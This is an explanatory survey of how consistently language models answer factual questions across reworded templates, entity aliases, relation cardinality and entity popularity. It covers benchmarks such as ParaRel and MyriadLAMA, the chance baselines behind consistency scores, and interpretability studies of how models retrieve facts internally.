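# How the consistency of language models' factual answers varies with relation, entity popularity and entity name

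## Facts, relations and names in a question to a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. In the process it picks up facts, and it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Its answers also depend on the question's wording. A model may give the right city for one wording of a question and a wrong city for another. Researchers call a model consistent if its answer stays the same across wordings that mean the same thing.

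The singer Stevie Wonder was born in Saginaw, Michigan. The questions "In what city was Stevie Wonder born?" and "Which city is Stevie Wonder's birthplace?" both ask for this fact, but they express the relation between person and place differently. A third question, "In what city was Stevland Hardaway Judkins born?", keeps the first wording but uses Wonder's birth name. A person who knew the fact and both names would give the same correct answer to all three, but language models sometimes do not. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, for the occupation of David Guetta and got "DJ". When they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, they got "actor".

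### Triples and templates

To study this across thousands of facts, researchers need them all in the same format. Most use Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Stevie Wonder, place of birth, Saginaw) or (Seinfeld, original network, NBC). The subject and object are usually entities, meaning people, places, companies, television series and other things that have their own entries. A question normally gives the subject and relation, and the answer is the object.

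A template turns triples into text using a sentence or question for one relation, with a blank for the subject. For example, "[S] was born in [O]" works for every person in the database, and the model has to supply the object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used templates to build a test called LAMA, with 41 Wikidata relations, up to 1,000 facts for each, and one handwritten template per relation. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could supply the missing object. They acknowledged that a different template would sometimes do better or worse, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. In their defence, they argued that an ordinary database is just as rigid, because a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the relation is stored as "works-for".

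Accepting that defence means giving up much of a language model's appeal as a source of facts, which is that people can question it in their own words. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote several templates for each relation, 328 in all for 38 relations. "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" are two of their paraphrases, rewordings that keep the meaning and the correct answer. In a sample of 100 pairs, the most common change was replacing a word with a synonym. Others changed the tense, the word order or the voice of the verb. They allowed some looseness, treating "was born in" and "is native to" as equivalent, though a child born on a journey is arguably not native to the town where it was born.

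The models in these two studies fill in blanks. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is trained on text with some of the words hidden and learns to restore them from the words on both sides. To test it, a researcher puts the subject into the template and a mask where the object should go. BERT assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and the most probable item counts as the answer. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence almost equal probabilities, with Naples slightly lower. When the probabilities are this close, a new wording could change the answer by shifting them only slightly.

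Blank-filling tests can only cover facts whose object is a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit), which rules out most longer names. Elazar and colleagues also restricted the model's choice to objects that occur with the relation in question, because a model might otherwise complete "originally aired on" with "tv", which is grammatical but doesn't answer the question.

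Current models generate a reply one token at a time, so a test can ask them a question and check whether the reply contains an accepted name for the object. Nishida and colleagues put fifteen worked examples before each question to show the model what form the answer should take. Unlike a single blank, a reply can contain several words, more than one answer or an admission of ignorance. In a third format, the model only judges whether a fact is true. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, posed the same fact as a question ("Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?") and as a statement to mark true or false. Recognising a name in the question is a different task from producing it, so figures from the different formats are hard to compare directly.

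### One correct answer or several

A relation's cardinality is how many subjects can share one object and how many objects one subject can have. Cardinality has four standard classes.

| Cardinality | Example relation | Question that asks for the object | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (1-1) | has capital | What is the capital of France? | One |
| Many-to-one (N-1) | place of birth | In what city was Stevie Wonder born? | One |
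| One-to-many (1-N) | birthplace of | Who was born in Saginaw? | Several |
| Many-to-many (N-M) | shares a border with | Which country borders Greece? | Several |

When someone asks for the object, only the second half of the label matters, so one-to-one and many-to-one relations are both single-answer relations, and the other two classes are multi-answer relations. Many people were born in Saginaw, for example, but Stevie Wonder has only one birthplace. Reversing a relation can change its class. "Birthplace of" holds the same facts as place of birth but is a multi-answer relation. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues describe predicting the "one" side of a relation as the well-posed case in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*.

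The labels are approximate because Bordes and colleagues assigned them from averages. They counted the object side of a relation as "one" if its subjects had fewer than 1.5 objects each on average. A relation can meet this threshold even if a fair number of its subjects have two correct objects. *BEAR* (2024), a later test in the LAMA line, gives "has language" as its example of a many-to-one relation, yet many countries and people have more than one language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) filtered their data in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* to keep only questions with a unique or primary expected answer.

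Even when a relation has only one correct answer, that answer can be given at different levels of detail. "Saginaw", "Michigan" and "the United States" are all correct answers to the question of where Stevie Wonder was born. Elazar and colleagues treat two different cities as contradictory answers, but not a city and its country.

### Canonical names and aliases

The canonical name of an entity is the one a reference source uses for it, usually the title of its Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's editors favour titles that readers will recognise and search for, so the footballer's article is called "Pelé" rather than "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". Any other name for the entity, such as a birth name, pseudonym or abbreviation, is an alias.

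Wikipedia's redirect pages also supply many aliases. A redirect sends a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times, for example, and editors tag many redirects with the reason for them. Nishida and colleagues picked 33 of these tags and sorted them into alternative names and abbreviations, spelling variants such as "Nicolas Sarközy", and common errors such as "Christian Ronaldo". They could not use every tag, because some redirects lead to a different thing. The title of a book, for instance, may redirect to its author.

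Most tests of factual knowledge use only the canonical name of each entity. A model that fails such a test may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but fail to retrieve it from that name. Testing one name per entity cannot distinguish between these two causes.

Names are also ambiguous, and more so for obscure entities. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, counted eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, which distinguishes them with a note in brackets after the name. If a question leaves out the note, the model's answer may be wrong for the intended river but right for another.

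### Popular entities and the long tail

Most of what people write and read is about a small number of entities. The many others, which people rarely mention in writing or look up, are called long-tail entities. In Dolma, the public text used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, He and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the entities they examined had fewer than 1,000 mentions and only about 5% had more than 100,000.

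The tail has no agreed starting point. Braslavski and colleagues ranked rivers by the yearly page views of their English Wikipedia articles and divided the list into three parts with equal total views. The top part held 81 of roughly 41,000 rivers. Wikidata has more than 400,000 rivers, and fewer than 10% of them have an English Wikipedia page, so a test that draws its obscure entities from Wikipedia leaves out the most obscure ones.

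For a study of language models, the most important measure of popularity is entity frequency, the number of times the training text mentions an entity under any of its names. Surface frequency counts only the mentions under one particular name. Stevie Wonder can have a very high entity frequency even though one of his names, "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", has a low surface frequency.

Most developers do not release their training text, so researchers use substitutes for how often an entity appears in it. *LMEnt* (2025) describes Wikipedia page views as the standard substitute, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) explicitly uses monthly page views for this purpose. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses the number of Wikidata statements about an entity; 62% of the entities in its sample have fewer than 20. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines seven statistics, including page views, the length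 of the Wikipedia article and the number of references supporting the entity's facts.

These measures often disagree. Researchers express their agreement as a correlation, which is 1 when two measures have a perfect linear relation or put entities in the same order, and 0 when they have no such relation. He and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between Wikidata counts and mentions in Dolma. Braslavski and colleagues found that the correlations between several Wikipedia and Wikidata measures differed across rivers, natural disasters and car models, and concluded that one measure cannot simply replace another.

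Page views give almost no indication of which of two obscure entities appeared more often in a model's training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, found an average rank correlation of about 0.76 between page views and mentions in the training text of newer OLMo models. But they used only the most and least mentioned entities of each type, 2,000 in all, so much of the 0.76 probably reflects the gap between the two groups. Among the least mentioned entities alone, the correlation fell to about 0.10, though some fall is expected in a narrower range.

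The disagreement is understandable because each number measures something different. Page views reflect what readers are curious about in a given period, so a news event can raise an entity's count long after a model's training text was complete. Wikidata statements reflect the work of editors and bulk imports, which may be why Wikidata includes so many rivers without articles. Mentions in training text come closest to measuring a model's exposure to an entity, but they are hard to count. A plain search for names will count the pronoun "us" as the United States unless someone removes that alias first, and software that tries to identify which entity a passage refers to also makes mistakes.

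A triple also contains two entities, and studies differ in whose popularity they measure. Most use the subject's. Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular when its object appears in many other facts. *LMEnt* counts the training passages that mention the subject and answer together, and reports that this count tracks a model's performance more closely than page views do. The choice of measure matters because a popular subject can have obscure facts, such as the name of a famous person's little-known sibling.

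### Consistency and accuracy

An answer is accurate if it is right, and a model is consistent if it gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Elazar and colleagues asked BERT in three wordings which company had developed Yahoo! Messenger, and each time it answered "Microsoft". The model was perfectly consistent but wrong, even though the correct answer, Yahoo, appeared in the question. It also answered "Cardiff" to all three wordings of a question about the capital of Wales, which was both consistent and right. A program that replied "London" to every question about a place of birth would also be perfectly consistent, even if it had no information about where anyone was born.

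With a multi-answer relation, a model can be inconsistent without being wrong. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania in one wording and Bulgaria in the next has changed its answer without making a mistake. With a single-answer relation, if two answers differ at the same level of detail, at least one of them is wrong. A model that answers every wording of such a question correctly must therefore also be consistent, so accuracy and consistency tend to rise together, to an extent that depends on the scoring rule.

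Language models are commonly said to answer consistently about popular entities and one-to-one relations, and far less consistently about long-tail entities, many-to-many relations and aliases. This is hard to test because these features tend to occur together. Only two of the 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA are one-to-one, including "capital of", and they supply 937 of about 34,000 facts. Questions about capitals largely concern countries and other places that many texts mention. A high score on them could come from the cardinality of the relation or from the popularity of the places, so a fair test has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

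## How consistency is scored and what distorts the score

The usual consistency scores don't mean the same thing in every group, so they don't allow a fair comparison between relations or between famous and obscure entities. A relation with few possible answers gets a higher score than one with many, even if the model is guessing, and one common score can go up as a model gets worse.

Most of the scores derive from ParaRel, the test that Elazar and colleagues built from their 328 templates. They took LAMA's template for each of 38 relations and added paraphrases from an older, automatically collected set, discarding the faulty ones. They then searched Wikipedia for other ways of linking a known subject and object, and wrote the rest themselves. Each relation has 2 to 20 templates. Graduate students compared a sample of the new templates with LAMA's originals and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases.

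ParaRel's consistency score covers only the 31 single-answer relations, and the seven multi-answer relations are scored separately. Each relation has a fixed list of candidate answers, which makes the test easier, and Elazar and colleagues expected consistency to be even lower without it.

### Three scores for the same answers

ParaRel's main score is pairwise consistency. A relation with n templates gives n(n−1)/2 pairs of wordings for each fact, and the score is the share of pairs in which the two answers match. If a model answers four wordings with A, A, A and B, three of the six pairs match, so the score is 50% even though three-quarters of the answers are the same. An answer that differs from all the others causes mismatches in 2/n of the pairs, which is every pair when a relation has two templates but a tenth of them when it has twenty.

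Consistent accuracy is stricter, since a fact counts only if the model gives the correct object in every wording. Correctness agreement is looser, since it counts a pair of answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. Elazar and colleagues list some of BERT-large's answers to three wordings of the same question, and the three scores for these answers are very different.

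| Question (correct answer) | BERT-large's answers | Pairs with the same answer | Pairs both right or both wrong | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw (Amsterdam) | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss (Nissan) | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Developer of iCloud (Apple) | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No |
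| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger (Yahoo) | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Capital of Wales (Cardiff) | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |

The three iCloud answers all differ, yet their correctness agreement is perfect. Researchers still use this measure because checking each free-form reply against a list of accepted answers is easier than deciding whether two wrong replies mean the same thing. Nishida and colleagues use it to compare answers given under an entity's canonical name with those given under its aliases. They report the pairs separately according to whether the model was right under the canonical name, because agreement between two right answers means something different from agreement between two wrong ones.

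Across ParaRel, BERT-large was right 48.1% of the time with LAMA's original templates. Its pairwise consistency was 61.1% and its consistent accuracy 29.5%, with wide variation between relations. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) reports results for Meta's 2023 LLaMA models on a cleaned-up version of the test. The largest, with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), reached 75% accuracy, 71% consistency and 43% consistent accuracy. BERT-large scored 48%, 60% and 29% on the same version, so accuracy had improved by 27 points and consistency by only 11.

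Consistent accuracy falls as a test adds wordings. A model that is right 90% of the time in each wording, independently of the others, will be right in both of two wordings for 81% of facts, in all of eight for 43%, and in all of twenty for 12%. The number of templates per relation in ParaRel varies this widely, so a relation can look fragile merely because it was tested with more wordings.

The opposite measure, the share of facts that a model gets right in at least one wording, can only rise as wordings are added. For BERT-large it was 65.7%. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, call the difference between the two shares the reliability gap and treat the higher share as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows. The gap is useful for comparing two models on the same questions, but very little use for comparing tests with different numbers of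 paraphrases. The higher share would also count a lucky guess in one wording out of twenty as knowledge.

### What guessing would score

A model with no information about a subject may still have picked up which answers are common for a relation. Suppose it guesses afresh for each wording and gives answer i with probability pᵢ. Two guesses are both answer i with probability pᵢ², so the probability that they agree on anything is

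p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

for a relation with k possible answers. If 90% of the guesses go to one answer and 10% to another, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. With ten equally likely answers it is ten times 0.01, or 10%. A question about which continent a place is on, where ParaRel has only five candidates, therefore starts from a much higher level than a question about which city someone was born in.

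Assuming that models guess independently is also generous, because most tests take the model's most probable answer, and a model that strongly favours one answer will give it every time. Elazar and colleagues included a program that always answers with the relation's most common object. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, and BERT-large was much less consistent.

Consistent accuracy does not remove the problem. The program never changes its answer, so its consistent accuracy is also 23.1%, only 6.4 points below BERT-large's. Both sizes of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored lower than the program, at 16.4% and 22.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the program, which takes the most common object from the test data itself. Even so, a consistent accuracy of 20% or 30% can't simply be read as the share of facts that a model has securely learned.

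Real models also repeat wrong answers. For the facts that BERT-large got wrong in every wording, its answers still matched in 48.1% of pairs, against 65.2% for facts that it got right at least once. Among the small versions of RoBERTa that Elazar and colleagues tested, one trained on a million tokens was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on ten million (29.8%) and a hundred million (31.5%), although it was the least accurate of the three. Often giving the same few answers would produce this pattern, but the model also had far fewer parameters than the others, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

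Correctness agreement has a different baseline, which depends on accuracy. If a model is right in a share a of cases, and success in one wording has no bearing on success in the other, then both answers are right with probability a² and both are wrong with probability (1−a)². Expected agreement is the sum,

a² + (1−a)².

This is 82% at an accuracy of 90%, falls to 50% at an accuracy of 50%, and returns to 82% at an accuracy of 10%. Below 50% accuracy, the score rises as accuracy falls. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, both in the original wording and across paraphrases, so its correctness agreement must be close to 100%.

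Faghih and colleagues avoid part of this by labelling "not attempted" separately, so that a switch between a wrong answer and a refusal counts as a change. Two different wrong answers still share a label. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings in 21.8% of questions. The model was right on 9.1% of questions with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so switches to or from a right answer can account for at most 15.9 of those points. At least 5.9 points must therefore come from switches between answering wrongly and not answering, which a plain right-or-wrong score would miss.

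### Comparing relations and popularity levels

The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that a model could have gained over it:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Statisticians call scores of this kind kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance can reverse the order of two relations. Suppose one relation has a 90/10 split between two answers and an observed consistency of 85%, while another has ten equally common answers and a consistency of 60%. Chance agreement is 0.82 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so the first has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17, and the second has a kappa of (0.60 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.56.

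Correctness agreement has the same problem when entities are grouped by popularity. Suppose a model is right about 90% of popular entities, 50% of moderately known ones and 10% of obscure ones, and that its correctness agreement in each group is halfway between the level expected by chance and 100%. The scores will be 91%, 75% and 91%, so the model will appear as consistent on obscure entities as on popular ones, and less consistent on those in between. Pairwise consistency on the same replies could fall steadily as popularity decreases if the wrong answers vary, or barely fall if the model keeps repeating one wrong answer. Whether consistency appears to collapse for obscure entities therefore depends partly on which score is used.

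Nishida and colleagues split the pairs by whether the model answered the canonical question correctly, so that pairs with a wrong canonical answer don't mask the results for pairs with a right one. Each half still has its own chance baseline. If a model is right about obscure entities 10% of the time under any name, chance alone will give 10% agreement where it answered the canonical question correctly and 90% where it did not.

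Neighbouring fields regularly correct agreement scores for accuracy. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applies a version of kappa to right and wrong answers across languages, to test whether a model solves the same problems in each language or merely the same number. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares the errors of models and people on questions about images, also estimates chance agreement by simulation, generating for each model 100 imaginary responders with the same accuracy and randomly placed errors. That method would apply directly to paraphrases. Some agreement above this baseline is inevitable because easy facts tend to be easy in every wording, and this shared difficulty is part of what a consistency study is meant to detect.

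Correction can also go too far when one answer dominates, because expected agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower the score sharply. An observed consistency of 98% becomes a kappa of 0.89 for the relation with the 90/10 split and 0.98 for the one with ten equal answers. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) describes this effect in a study that uses language models to label arguments. The corrected score made some types of text look less reliably labelled, although raw agreement was highest for those types. For a program that always replies "London", expected agreement is 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Reporting the raw score, the expected score and the accuracy together is safest.

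### Answer format and the MyriadLAMA test

BERT-large's pairwise consistency was 61.1% on ParaRel but 17.1% on MyriadLAMA, a larger test from *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024). Most of the differences between the tests make it harder to score well on MyriadLAMA. It has no list of candidate answers, includes relations with more than one correct answer, and varies the subject's name as well as the template, with an average of 2.47 names per subject.

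It also has 100 templates for each of 41 relations. Zhao wrote five by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase each of them 19 times. Many of the handwritten templates are deliberately loose. "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]" is used for place of death, and one template for a shared border says you can go through one country to reach the other. In a sample of 200 templates, Zhao judged that 83% held for every fact in their relation, compared with 90.5% for ParaRel's. Some of the changed answers are therefore answers to a slightly different question. In general, consistency depends heavily on how much the paraphrases differ. The smallest BERT gave matching answers in 29% of pairs when both templates came from the same handwritten original, and in 11% when they came from different ones.

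Zhao and colleagues ask models that write free text for a one-word answer and vary the solved examples before the question. These are the results for Llama3-8B, which Meta released in 2024.

| Examples before the question | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | One-word replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 2.4% | 16% |
| Four, from any relation | 52% | 22% | 81% |
| Four, from the same relation | 69% | 37% | 91% |
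| Four, with the same template | 73% | 40% | 92% |

Consistency rises from 0.024 to 0.40 without any change to the model. Part of this increase is real, because the examples show the model what kind of answer to give and accuracy doubles. But the first row can't be a fair measure of whether the model contradicts itself. If a model is right in 34% of wordings on average, it must be right in both wordings for at least 0.34², or about 12%, of pairs. Differences between facts can only raise this figure. Only 2.4% of pairs counted as matching, so most pairs of right answers must have counted as disagreements.

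This can happen because of the matching rules. A reply is correct if it contains the right object. Two replies match only if one contains the whole of the other after the software reduces words to their basic forms. If the right object is "Tokyo", two long sentences that include it would both be correct but would usually fail to match.

By the same arithmetic, the 73% accuracy in the last row implies that both answers were right in at least 53% of pairs. Consistency was 40%, so at least 13% of all pairs had two right answers that didn't match. Almost all the replies in that row were a single word, so length can't be the main reason. Some of these pairs probably contain two different correct objects, such as the guitar and the piano for an instrument that John Lennon played, and others may be two names for the same object.

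Other models also tended to be more consistent when they gave more one-word replies, though the pattern is less clear. With no examples, Llama2-7B and the version of Llama3-8B that Meta trained to follow instructions were about as accurate as plain Llama3-8B, at 34% and 36%. They gave one-word replies much more often, in 48% and 79% of cases, and their consistency was 13% and 17%, compared with 2.4% for plain Llama3-8B. The instruction-following version of Llama2-7B was an exception. It gave one-word replies in 91% of cases but had a consistency of 12%, though its accuracy was also lower.

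Answer options, by contrast, raise scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models chose from the options in standard benchmarks and gave the same answer across all paraphrases for around 70% to 85% of questions. This is far higher than anything in the table, even though requiring all answers to match is stricter than comparing them in pairs. A short list of options limits how many different answers a model can give and removes differences in wording.

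MyriadLAMA varies both names and templates, but Zhao and colleagues measured the two effects separately only for BERT. The three BERT models gave matching answers in 50% to 57% of pairs when only the name changed, and in 11% to 15% when only the template changed. Templates clearly had the larger effect on BERT, but the templates in this test are unusually loose, and an alias such as a birth name may be much harder than the average Wikidata alias. The published consistency scores for Llama3-8B and the other text-writing models combine both kinds of change, so the 0.40 can't be divided between names and templates.

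### Two names for the same answer

Answers have aliases too. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, give the example of a question about who runs Apple. Their model answered "Tim Cook", who was chief executive at the time, but the test marked this wrong because it accepted only "Timothy Donald Cook". If a model gives the short name for one wording of a question and the full name for another, a comparison of the text will wrongly count the answers as inconsistent.

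Si and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they added aliases to the accepted answers in three tests. It rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are entities, by 1.5 on Natural Questions and by 0.7 on SQuAD. For each test, they then read fifty answers that were marked right only after the aliases were added, and judged at least 47 of them to be correct. Longer alias lists can also cause wrong answers to be marked right, since one database gave "France" as an alias of Paris.

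The effect on consistency could be larger or smaller than the effect on accuracy, because a model may always use the same name for an entity. Nishida and colleagues accept any listed alias of the correct object. This is enough to measure correctness agreement, but measuring pairwise consistency also requires the aliases of every wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues' rule matches "guitars" with "a guitar" but not "UK" with "Britain", and it would wrongly match "York" with "New York".

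ParaRel's fixed lists prevent most of these mismatches, but some lists contain overlapping answers. Hagström and colleagues found such overlaps in 12 of the 30 relations they kept. The list for birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, and the list for fields of work includes both biology and science. ParaRel counts switching between such answers as inconsistent, even though Elazar and colleagues' definition would not.

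Some of the facts were also faulty. The data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, so a question meant to have one answer had two accepted answers. The official-language relation had 280 such duplicates among 900 entries, and Hagström and colleagues dropped it. They also marked templates that produce awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh", and subjects that contain their own answer, such as the Nokia N9. Measured consistency differed with each of these features in every model they tested. A difference between two relations may therefore come from their candidate lists or their grammar.

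### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Another approach is to look at the probabilities behind the answers. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, propose a score called KaRR, which measures how much more probable the correct object becomes when the model has both the subject and the relation. For subject s, relation r and object o, it combines two ratios:

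KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ).

For Shakespeare's occupation, the numerator of both ratios is the probability of "playwright" after text such as "Shakespeare worked as a". The first ratio divides this by the probability of "playwright" after text about Shakespeare with no particular relation, such as "Shakespeare married a". The second divides it by the probability when the relation is the same but the subject could be anyone, as in "Thomas Edison worked as a". Each probability is summed over the object's names, so "dramatist" counts too, and averaged over the subject's names and the relation's templates. The sum accounts for answer-side aliases, and the second ratio addresses much of the guessing problem because it is only 1 for an answer that is equally likely for every subject.

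A fact counts as known if its KaRR score is above 22. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share of facts counted as known for GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, would match human judgements on 200 facts. They then measured the rank correlation between scores and human ratings of the same model on 410 facts. The correlation was 0.43 for KaRR and 0.22 for ParaRel's consistent accuracy. It was 0.32 for a plain average of the correct answer's probability over the same names and templates, so about half of KaRR's improvement over consistent accuracy doesn't depend on the ratios. In another test, they replaced correct objects with common but false ones. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known, compared with 2.7% for consistent accuracy and none for the plain average.

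The ratios can also distort the score. If an object has a probability of one-half for the relation in general, the second ratio cannot exceed 2, so the first must reach 242 for the fact to count. A rare object can pass with a probability of only 5%, provided that both comparison probabilities are around 0.1%, even though the model would seldom give that answer. KaRR also requires access to a model's probabilities, so it cannot be used on systems that return only text. And because it averages over wordings, a strong result on one wording can let a fact pass even if the model fails on another. A high KaRR score is therefore evidence that a model has a fact, but checking whether its answers change still requires comparing them.

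## How a language model retrieves a fact internally

The best-supported account of how a model retrieves a fact has four steps. Given the prompt "Stevie Wonder was born in the city of", the model first combines the tokens of the name into a representation of the person. It then adds facts about him to that representation, carries the relation to the end of the prompt, and uses the relation to select "Saginaw". The model processes the name and the relation separately for much of the process, so an unfamiliar alias and an unusual wording of the relation could make retrieval fail at different steps.

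Experiments support each step, but mostly in small models and on questions the models answered correctly. Some evidence also suggests that the parts of a model that matter for a fact change with the question's wording, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that the model retrieves the same stored fact for every phrasing.

### Layers, attention and MLPs

Nearly all the models in these experiments are transformers that generate text from left to right. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises. GPT-2 XL, used in several of the experiments, has 48 layers. A token's vector at a given layer is the model's representation of that token.

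Each layer adds two things to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. It has several parts, called heads, and each head has its own weights that determine which tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the vector and adds a vector of its own when that pattern is present. If h is the representation of token i after layer l, a is the contribution from attention and m is the contribution from the MLP, then

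hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l).

The last token's vector in the final layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

In models of this kind, attention can draw only on earlier tokens. The representations of the name are therefore identical in "Stevie Wonder was born in" and "Stevie Wonder is a native of", and any difference between the two answers must come from how the model processes the later words. The question "In what city was Stevie Wonder born?" puts most of the relation before the name, so the relation can affect how the model processes the name. BERT attends to both earlier and later tokens, so the relation can always affect its representation of the name.

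*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple picture of how an MLP could hold a fact. One neuron is active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight connects it to an output that means "in San Francisco". Real models, however, represent far more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) acknowledges that its own diagram of the process simplifies this.

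### Which parts of the prompt matter

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a method for finding where a model processes a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If this makes "Seattle" more probable again, the restored vector carries information that the model needs for the answer.

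Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The last layers at the end of the prompt were also important, and attention mattered more there. This was less surprising, since the model makes its prediction at that point.

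Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLPs were necessary by keeping those at the last name token in their noisy state while restoring vectors as before. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in a higher layer helped almost as much as before. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output its stored properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

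They tested this by changing the weights of one MLP so that the model would associate the Space Needle with Paris. Edits of this kind succeeded 99.8% of the time on a standard set of facts. This is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it appears, because Hase and colleagues later changed facts by editing other layers, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply the answer, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere.

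### Recognising the entity

The last token of a name matters because it is the first position where the model has processed the whole name. "Stevie" could begin the name of many people, and "Wonder" is an ordinary word. The early layers have to combine the two words into a representation of one person, and ideally they would produce a similar representation for any of that person's names.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested how well the internal vectors of five models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, distinguish entities. They collected the vectors at the last token of each name in sentences that mention known entities, then checked whether vectors for the same entity lay close together and apart from those for other entities. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names,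 such as Georgia, which is both a country and a US state, and between 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with several names. For entities with several names, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers.

Scores dropped noticeably for entities that have several names with little in common. Sakata and colleagues measured how much two names differ by the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. When that share was above 80%, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.5. One such entity is the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

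The experiment was also easier for the models than answering a short question would be. Each model read every sentence twice, and the vectors came from the second reading, after the words on both sides of the name had appeared. A sentence about a basketball match gives far more clues to what "Taugrés" is than the question "In what city is Taugrés based?" Sakata and colleagues also compressed the vectors to 20 numbers with a method that finds differences between entities. This helps separate the entities, although ordinary word vectors compressed the same way scored much lower.

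In some models a single neuron seems to do much of the work of recognition. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one entity whatever the text says about it. They put 200 popular entities into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron in seven models by

(average activation)² / (standard deviation of activation),

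after adjusting for how active each neuron normally is. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly and steadily to the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

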